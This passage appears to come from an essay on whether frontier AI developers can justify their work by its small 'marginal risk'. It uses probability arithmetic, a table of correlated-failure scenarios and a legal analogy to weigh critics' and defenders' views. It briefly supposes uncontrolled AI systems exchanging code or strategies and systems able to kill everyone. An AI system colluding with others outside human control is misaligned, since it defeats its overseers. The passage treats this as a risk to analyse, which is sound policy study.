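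The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because companies train their models in similar ways. If the first system fails, the second probably has the same flaw. Let p be the chance that each system fails, and q the chance that the second fails given that the first does. The chance of at least one failure is then

p + p − pq = p(2 − q),

so the second system adds p(1 − q). With independent risks, q equals p and the second system adds 0.99 percentage points. If q is one half, it adds 0.5 points. If one failure always means the other, it adds nothing.

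Failures at different companies can be correlated because it is uncertain whether the training method they share is safe. In every row of the table, a single system has a 1% chance of failure, but the rows differ in how much the companies share the cause of failure.

| Source of the 1% risk | One company | Two companies | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 1% | 1.99% | 9.6% |
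| 10% chance of a shared flaw, which makes each system fail one time in ten | 1% | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| 2% chance of a shared flaw, which makes each system fail one time in two | 1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw, which makes every system fail | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the second row, the companies share a method that may be flawed, but ten of them are still more than six times as dangerous as one. A shared method therefore does not by itself make an extra developer harmless. The defence works only if the flaw, when present, makes failure so likely that one system would be enough to cause the disaster.

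The table also leaves out ways extra developers could make things worse. Williams and colleagues point out that several uncontrolled systems might exchange code or strategies. More competitors may also make developers rush, which would raise the 1% itself.

### Can everyone's contribution be small?

In the third row of the table, each of the ten companies can compare the world as it is with a world in which only the other nine exist, and truthfully say that its own system adds just 0.002 percentage points of risk. These contributions add up to 0.02 points, but together the companies impose a risk of 2%. No company counts the remaining 99% of that risk as its own, because each includes the other nine in its baseline.

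Critics of marginal risk object that it is just the excuse that everyone else is doing it, which people rarely accept from someone who endangers others' lives. If a virus laboratory had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding an equally careless laboratory nearby would not make that risk acceptable. Critics also doubt that each company's share of the risk is small enough to justify its work. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so dividing the total risk equally would give each between a third and a tenth of it. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

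One reply is that dividing the total risk by the number of developers overstates each developer's marginal risk when one disaster is enough to kill everyone. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The risk is 72% with one developer, 86% with two and 89% with three. The third adds about three points, far less than a third of the total. The arithmetic is right, but it is an odd defence, since the third developer adds so little risk only because the other two are already so likely to kill everyone.

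The critics also complain that a company can always make its marginal risk smaller by taking smaller steps. If one release would add too much risk, the company can spread the same progress over ten releases and compare each with the one before. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total rises by ten points a month. A limit on the yearly increase from all companies together would prevent this, but no single company can enforce one.

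Defenders answer that the critics have misunderstood the motives of careful companies. These companies, they say, build dangerous systems because they believe that taking part improves the odds of a good outcome, through safety research or by setting an example, and not because their share of the harm is small. Anthropic gives reasons of this kind. This argument is better than pointing to a small marginal risk, but it needs different evidence. The company has to show that its research and example reduce the danger by more than its models and its part in the competition increase it. Anthropic now has to discuss such benefits when it relies on marginal risk, but it judges them itself.

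Each company may also believe that it is the responsible one. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid those risks, but the companies that pose them could, and those companies can call Anthropic's risks unavoidable too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

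How hard it is for companies to stop together depends on what each would want if the others stopped. If a single project is so dangerous that no company would run it even without competition, each company needs only good evidence that the others will stop too. If a company would rather go ahead while the others stop, somebody also has to enforce the agreement. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

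Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can correctly say that the worker would have developed the cancer without its mine. If a court held a company liable only when the illness would not have happened without it, all five would escape liability. When several parties contribute to the same harm, courts in some countries reject that test and hold all of them liable.
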